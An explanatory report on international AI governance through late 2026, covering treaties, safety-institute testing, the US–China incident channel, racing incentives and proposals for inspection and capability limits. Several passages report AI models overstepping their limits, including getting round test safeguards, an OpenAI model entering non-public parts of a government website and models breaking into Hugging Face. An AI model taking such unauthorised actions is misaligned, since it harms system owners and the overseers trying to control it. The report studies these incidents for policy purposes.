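The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, Britain and the United States, then under President Biden, signed on the first day. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by Council members, and it binds only those that ratify it.

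Governments that ratify the convention must ensure that public bodies use AI in ways that respect human rights, and must consider banning uses that do not. But each government may choose how to address the risks that private companies create. Governments need not apply the convention to national security, and it does not cover national defence. The rules could help a person wrongly flagged for fraud by a welfare agency's software, but whether a company may release a frontier model would still depend on national law.

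The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, after talks known as the Hiroshima process. Its 11 actions include testing models, reporting incidents and marking AI-generated content. The code is voluntary, and a company that ignores it risks only bad publicity. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' own reports on how they follow it.

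### Testing the same model in different countries

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. In November 2024 nine countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) and the EU formed an international network of such institutes. China is not a member. The network tries to develop tests that give comparable results across countries. In late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its British and American members had already removed the word from their own names.

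The members have run several joint tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. The second covered ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the automated grading. The third, in 2025, examined agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents are harder to test consistently because testers also have to choose which tools an agent gets and how many steps it may take.

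The number of attempts allowed per task can by itself change whether a model passes a safety test. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of completing any hacking task in a set each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt per task will record a success rate of about 40%. An institute that allows three attempts and counts any success will record 1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 78%. If the two institutes' governments had agreed to restrict models that complete more than half of the tasks, only the second government would restrict this model.

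Common rules would therefore require a common procedure as well as a common limit, and the network's work helps prepare for that. But no member has to accept another's results or act on its own findings.

### Two scientific assessments

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. It reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. About 100 experts contributed to each of the first two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The report does not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can use the same evidence, but they still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The United States declined to endorse the second edition.

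The UN has since created its own scientific panel. Its 40 members assess the opportunities and risks of non-military AI, a much broader subject than the safety report's. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel's assessments, like the safety report, inform policy but don't prescribe it.

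The panel presented its first assessment in Geneva in July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 170 countries attended, far more than at any of the four summits, along with companies and civil society groups. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, co-led the work on safety. In Bogantes Zamora and Finlay's *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they report that the delegations found some common ground. However, they also identify several things that are missing:

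- a formal route for the panel's evidence into the negotiations, since scientists and diplomats now work on separate tracks
- a common baseline for safety, grounded in human rights law and built from existing texts such as the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and technical standards
- a trust fund to pay for poorer participants, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel
- cross-border trials in which a few countries test how their different regulations work together, as financial regulators already do

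The first item is the easiest to supply, and Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want it in place before the next round of talks in May 2027. The baseline would be harder. They think developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, but the texts they want to build on mostly contain no such thresholds. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own, and the main international standards set no level of safety. Combining these documents would give countries a shared list of procedures, but they would still have to negotiate the thresholds.

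### The call of 21 September 2026

In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal. Its 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

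Most of the countries were European, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Denmark. The others were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign. Britain, South Korea, France and India, which hosted the four summits, did not sign at the launch either. The appeal remained open, and 26 countries supported it by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

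The signatories pointed to AI systems that had recently got round test safeguards and broken into real computer systems. They made three demands, each addressed to a different group:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
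3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, support verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

These demands go further than the Paris and New Delhi declarations, but they do not bind even the signatories. The first demand is for "mandatory" testing, but it is addressed to companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their rivals. EU members already have a law that requires tests of the most capable models, while most of the other signatories would have to pass one. The signatories also have limited influence because most of the companies they want to control are American or Chinese.

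Two further meetings took up the same ideas. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that on 9 November in Paris, Finland, other governments, researchers and leading AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Two weeks later, Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the September appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

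In Bridgetown, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to act on his request.

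### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held a round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The talks resumed in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement brings AI before senior officials who meet regularly, but it also means a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the talks.

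Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington for a three-day summit. He and President Trump agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed that their governments would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Each government then published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

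| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel covers | SI incidents | AI incidents |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text does not use the term. The difference may only be in wording, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But neither text defines its term. If American officials interpreted "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models, an incident involving an older model could qualify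 for an alert under the Chinese text but not the American one.

The larger gap is over which incidents the United States and China must report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify these incidents, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

An incident in June 2026 shows why the threshold matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the website had been Chinese, American officials would have had nothing to report under a threshold based on harm, but one based on unauthorised access to a government system would have required them to call Beijing, assuming OpenAI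 had told them.

Each government has reason to want a high threshold for its own reports, because a rival could learn from an alert what a model can do and where its developer's controls failed. But failing to report is also dangerous, because Chinese officials who found an American model in their systems might mistake an accident for an attack. EconoTimes cites a similar warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He compares the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, and argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a shared understanding of how to respond.

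On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out American aims for the next talks with China. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention these subjects. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested that the countries start by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder even this.

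### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen and talked about AI, among other subjects. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he also said he would not allow strong regulations to "control and suppress" the technology.

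The separate session of the dialogue planned for November may not have taken place. The governments had announced no date by 17 November, and neither appears to have reported holding the session by early December. The leaders' meeting may have served as the promised exchange, but the leaders did not publicly settle the threshold, the staffing or the procedure after an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

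The most specific result concerned weapons. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. A drone that chooses by itself to attack one vehicle would break the first rule but might not break the second.

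In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding between Xi and President Trump covers many more weapons but is less clear about the human's role. An officer who approves 200 targets in a minute because software recommended them is "involved" but hardly in control. Neither side has explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

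There is also reason for caution. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on its responsible use, but the United States and China declined. Their agreement in Shenzhen may mean that they prefer to deal with each other directly, or simply that an unwritten principle is easier to accept.

### What each side thinks the rules are for

The Trump administration wants international talks to prevent accidents and misunderstandings without slowing American companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Bessent argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American laboratories to keep their lead. This view is consistent with supporting an incident channel while opposing a common limit on development. But it depends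 on the main danger coming from Chinese models. Keeping the lead gives no protection against an accident in the leading laboratory, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's models.

Chinese officials connect safety with every country's right to develop AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, supports discussion within the UN and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. In September 2026 the government called its dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). China's emphasis on the right to develop AI appeals to countries that resent American dominance. It also suits China, which wants access to American chips and the freedom to keep its own definition of harmful content. The United States tightened its restrictions on those chips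 three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

EU officials regard international rules mainly as an extension of protections already in EU law. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, so the Commission can act without a global agreement. But similar rules elsewhere would make the Act easier to enforce and reduce the disadvantage to European firms. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the September call, and the EU signed the Council of Europe convention. American officials often see European rules as a burden on their companies, so Washington is unlikely to accept the Act as a global model.

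Many lower-income countries have a more basic problem, because they use AI systems they cannot test. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, argued in Bridgetown that a country cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate AI systems, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). She therefore considers safety and inclusion inseparable. Guterres likewise wanted each country to be able to check that a system works safely in local conditions. The institutes' multilingual tests support their argument, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Kiswahili.

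The Bridgetown participants asked governments, companies and charities to provide basic computing power through shared regional pools of the chips that run AI models, Xinhua reports. The participants see access to chips as part of safety, whereas American officials restrict exports of the most advanced chips for security reasons. These positions could conflict even though the restrictions are aimed at China, because the rules announced in November also cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A regional pool with advanced American chips might therefore have to turn Chinese customers away, which would force its members to take a side in a rivalry that many of them want to avoid.

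## Proposals for common global rules

Rivalry also discourages caution, because a government or company that slows AI development for safety may fall behind one that does not. Proposals for common global rules are meant to reduce that risk. They differ mainly in how they would detect careless developers and what would happen to them afterwards.

### Why haste wins without rules

Suppose two developers or two countries, A and B, each choose between care and haste. Care means taking the time to test a model and build safeguards. The table shows each outcome's value to A and then to B, in arbitrary units.

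| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is hasty | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by being hasty whatever B does. By being hasty, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B is hasty. The same is true for B, so both choose to be hasty and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful doesn't change the outcome, because each side would still gain by breaking the promise.

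Adding an inspector who catches a hasty player with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F* lowers the average payoff from haste by *pF*. Against a careful rival, haste then yields 4 − *pF* and care yields 3. Against a hasty rival, haste yields 1 − *pF* and care yields 0. In both cases care is the better choice once *pF* exceeds 1. An inspector who catches half of all violations needs a penalty above 2, while one who catches a tenth needs a penalty above 10. If the inspector also wrongly punishes careful players with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > 1, so no penalty is large enough to deter haste if careful and hasty players are equally likely to be punished.

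The example leaves out some things that make cooperation easier. Real rivals meet repeatedly. If each stays careful only until the other cheats, a cheater gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so care is the better choice whenever the chance of another round is above one in three. This works only if each can see what the other did, and it fails if winning a single round is decisive, as some people expect in a race to superintelligence. A hasty developer may also be harmed by its own accidents. If they reduce its payoff by more than 1 on average, haste is a mistake even without an inspector.

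Other omitted factors make cooperation harder. With ten players, one holdout can tempt the rest to stop cooperating. A careless developer may believe that it is careful. Governments also care who wins. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. An American official who agrees will fear falling behind China far more than France, so the two rivalries need different payoff tables.

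### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described much the same trap, in which each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

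Their employers went further on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the most detailed plan. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

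He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can, and he argues that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some bank supervisors have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
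2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, since competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

OpenAI also accepted embedded evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*). In terms of the two-player example, the evaluators raise the chance of detection but impose no penalty. Amodei's November essay also outlines legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such legislation could impose a penalty within one country.

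Elon Musk, who supported Amodei, suggested a cheaper form of inspection in which competitors get a week or two to examine each other's new models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, so this method could produce many false accusations.

Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang rejected a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that laboratories already face "significant liability" and can each set a safe pace, and Huang said market forces made new laws unnecessary. Both are in effect claiming that a developer already loses more than it gains by rushing. That is plausible for faults that drive customers away, but much less so for the largest disasters, which liability does little to deter.

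The companies that called for a slowdown also had reasons to keep going. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list profit, global competition and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to slowing down. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. A company could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still speed up, because it would lose out by slowing down alone. But a company that only wanted to slow its rivals would behave in the same way.

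By the end of November, both leading companies had paused part of their work. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which weakened its competitive position. In the two-player example, neither company would pause alone. The companies may therefore fear accidents, new laws or damage to their reputations more than the example assumes, although each can end its own pause at any time.

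### Four designs for international rules

An international agreement has to supply both detection and a penalty, and the main designs are stronger on one than the other.

| Design | Model in another field | Who would detect haste | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition of national tests | Approval of aircraft and medicines | National testing bodies | Loss of access to foreign markets |
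| Shared measurements and incident reporting | Aviation safety reports | Mostly the developers themselves | Little beyond bad publicity |
| Inspection agency | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | International inspectors | Sanctions, if governments agree on them |
| Agreed limits on capability | Nuclear arms control | Whoever runs the agreed tests | Whatever the agreement provides, or a renewed race |

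### Mutual recognition and certified countries

Under mutual recognition, each country tests models itself and accepts the results of countries that meet an agreed standard. A model that passed in Japan could go on sale in Canada without being tested again. Developers save time, and small countries benefit from tests they could not afford to run. The EU and the United States already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories.

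If countries accept each other's AI safety tests, the weakest point is the most lenient tester, because developers will apply there and every other country will accept its mistakes. Aviation authorities around the world had relied heavily on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The European authority then insisted on its own review before it let the aircraft return to service.

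*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or blocs such as the EU, if their AI rules and enforcement met a minimum standard. Each jurisdiction would still license and inspect its own companies. Certified members would refuse imports that contain or depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions chips. Aviation has a similar arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits national authorities, and the United States stops foreign airlines from opening new routes to it if their home country's oversight is inadequate.

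Certification provides a penalty without requiring a world police force, and the international auditors would see few company secrets. The penalty would work well against a small country that tried to attract reckless developers but badly against the United States or China, because a ban on everything made with American or Chinese AI would hurt the countries imposing it at least as much as the country it targeted. The plan also leaves out military AI.

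Sam Altman's proposal of July 2026 has a related penalty, the loss of access to AI technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes his plan for a body of government representatives, independent technical experts and others that would set standards, analyse risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Losing access would be serious for a country with no frontier models of its own. But China has its own, and a forum led by the United States is unlikely to cut off American companies. The forum would therefore have the most power over the countries that contribute least to the danger.

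Bogantes Zamora and Finlay's proposals for the UN are a more modest start. The cross-border trials would show where countries' rules conflict before they rely on one another's tests, the common baseline would set the minimum that every tester must meet, and the trust fund would give poorer countries a say in that minimum. The proposals add no penalty, but they would show whether mutual recognition can work before much depends on it.

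### Shared measurements and incident reporting

Countries cannot limit the pace of automated research until they agree on how to measure it. One company might report that AI does half of its research because AI writes half of its code. Another might count only the experiments that a model planned and ran without help, and report 5% for the same activity. An agreement that capped AI's share of research at 20% would restrict the first company but not the second.

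On 21 September 2026 OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on this problem, in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The proposed standards could cover three areas, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*:

- progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much autonomous research happens inside a company
- human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger immediate review by a person
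- incidents, which developers would classify by common levels of severity, track and report

OpenAI wants to build on the existing network of AI safety institutes, with the American testing body and national industry groups setting the standards. It points to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority. The standards "would not be licenses", and each government would decide whether to put them into law. OpenAI's list of institutes does not include a Chinese one. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that Washington was separately exploring a hotline with Beijing at the time. Chinese officials might therefore have received warnings about incidents classified on a scale they had no part in designing.

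This design requires little from governments, which makes it the easiest to adopt. Its main weakness is that developers report on themselves. An honest company that reports 40 incidents will look worse than a secretive one that reports three. The United States reduces this problem in aviation by letting pilots report their mistakes to NASA in confidence. Pilots who do so usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. But AI incidents can be easier to hide than plane crashes, because a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory may leave no evidence outside it. Embedded evaluators could check that the reports are complete.

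### What inspectors could see

An AI inspection agency would check compliance directly, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Countries declare their material to the IAEA, and its inspectors count it, seal it and monitor it with cameras. The IAEA's board can report violations to the UN Security Council. SiliconANGLE notes that inspectors can physically examine aircraft and enrichment plants, but outsiders can see little of what happens in the data centres where developers train frontier models.

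Data centres and chips are easier to observe than AI models. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Californian law, would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days if each chip could perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but achieved only 40% of that in practice. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw nearly 50 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a site of that size and its cooling equipment, and electricity companies know how much power it uses. Only a few firms make the most advanced chips, so an agency could also record where each one goes.

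Inspectors who found all 32,000 chips would still not know what the chips were doing, because the same hardware can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that chips occasionally store a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips and check the records against the developer's account of its work. If a developer secretly used 1% of its declared chips for undeclared training, checking 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of catching it, since the chance of missing every misused chip is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%.

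Inspectors cannot sample undeclared chips. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA until 1991, partly because inspectors concentrated on the sites it had declared. Better training methods would also make training easier to hide. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the run that took 32,000 chips would take about 400 after four years, few enough to fit in an ordinary commercial building. Inspecting data centres is therefore most useful for the newest and largest models, and becomes less useful as others catch up.

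The IAEA is also a weaker precedent than Altman suggests. Its inspections did not limit the American and Soviet arsenals, which grew while the agency was operating. The treaty that makes its inspections compulsory for most countries lets five states keep nuclear weapons. For AI, the countries most in need of inspection are the leaders in the field, and they would have to admit inspectors to some of their most valuable companies.

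### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November OpenAI proposed two principles, quoted in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is asking AI laboratories to agree on these limits. OpenAI wants the first safeguard check to concern how well people can monitor a model.

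To judge when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

Suppose a model gives four words the probabilities ½, ¼, ¼ and ⅛. They multiply to 1/256, so the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A lower score is better.

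Perplexity takes little computation to calculate and tends to improve as developers train larger models on more text. But it is only a proxy for danger, because further training or better software tools can make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity. Scores are comparable only if every model predicts the same text, divided into words or parts of words in the same way, and a model already trained on that text will score misleadingly well. Perplexity also cannot be used to set a limit "relative to people", because language models already predict text better than people do.

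Nuclear arms control had a similar problem with proxies. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Each estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, which travel differently through different rock. American officials said the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit, but many seismologists doubted it. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure. A 16-year delay would be far too long for AI.

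OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That fairly describes the current text, since a limit that can always evolve may never stop anyone. But most companies' frameworks are already based on requiring safeguards before each step. The new element is that rivals would face the same requirement at the same point. This would remove the advantage of going first, but only if someone other than the developers decided whether the evidence was good enough.

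A common limit also favours whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and supports both cooperation with China on safety and continued controls on chip exports. Chinese officials may see this as a request to stay behind. They would have more reason to accept if the limit applied only to dangerous AI abilities, such as attacking power grids.

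### The case against a single standard

Some opponents of a single global standard think it is too early to set one, not that AI should be regulated less. Researchers still disagree about how to design tests that stay valid as models improve, and a treaty is harder to correct than a law because every party has to accept the correction. If governments had agreed on detailed rules in 2023, they would have written them for chatbots and might still be renegotiating them now that models work as agents.

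Supporters can answer with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It first required a 50% cut in the main damaging chemicals, and within three years its members had agreed to phase them out. Members can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty. The protocol also restricts trade with outsiders, much like the certification plan, and has a fund for poorer members, much like the UN trust fund. AI is a harder case, because scientists could measure the chemicals and industry could develop substitutes. The example still shows that governments can start with a weak rule and strengthen it.

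Uniform rules also prevent countries from learning from one another, and they can spread one mistake everywhere. International banking rules once let banks hold little capital against highly rated mortgage securities. Banks in many countries bought them and took losses at the same time when the securities lost most of their value in 2007 and 2008. This is a strong argument against identical rules for hiring tools or medical software, where a country can try a rule and reverse it. It is much weaker for a model that could help to cause a pandemic, because one country's failed experiment would also kill people in neighbouring countries.

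Some also fear that one state or a few companies would write the rules for everyone. OpenAI wants the United States to lead, and most of the recent proposals come from companies that the rules would cover. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed a deliberate pace but insisted that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Microsoft has commercial reasons to say so, since it both competes and works with the laboratories. The Toda Peace Institute objects to Amodei's coalition of democracies on similar grounds. It argues that a system that excludes much of the world will struggle with verification and legitimacy, although a failure of control would harm both members and outsiders.

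A few countries can agree faster than 170, and rules covering the leading American companies would already reduce the risk. But a small coalition would then need to inspect data centres in countries that had no say in its rules. Opening membership to any country that meets published conditions would partly address this objection, though those countries would still have no say in setting the conditions.

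Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question how much to rely on any control over models. They regard AI as transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in capability does. They therefore think institutions have some time to adapt, though they need serious reform. They favour a broad range of defences, of which aligning models with human intentions is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients after a cyberattack has a defence that works whichever model the attacker used.

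Resilience has a large advantage over treaties, because a country can build it without anyone else's consent and no rival can gain by cheating. It also protects against models that inspectors miss. But hospitals and power companies take years to replace old systems, and Amodei fears that AI capabilities will grow too quickly for them to keep up. Preparation also cannot undo the deaths a new pathogen causes before a vaccine exists. Kapoor and colleagues want a portfolio of defences, which leaves room for a few international rules, so their disagreement with people who want those rules is largely about whether resilience or the rules deserve more money and attention.

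### What rivals could share at little cost

Rivals can cooperate before they settle all of these disagreements. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They included people from leading American AI companies and Chinese research institutions. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control systems after release.

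It also identifies work that competitors could share because it benefits all of them and gives none of them much of an advantage. It compares these competitors to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for every order but exchange safety information. In the two-player example, the careful player loses almost nothing by sharing such work, even if the other player shares nothing in return.

Some safety research is harder to share. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer, but also makes it a better product. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could teach others to do the same. American and Chinese scientists could more easily exchange definitions of an incident, methods for reporting how many attempts a test allowed, and evidence that a safeguard had failed, without instructions for defeating it.

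Research on verification may be the most valuable thing for the two governments to share. A chip that could prove what it had been used for, without revealing the model, would help both, since neither is likely to accept a limit it cannot check. They could test such a chip together on a harmless model in a neutral country, and learn whether its proof can be faked before either promises to slow down.
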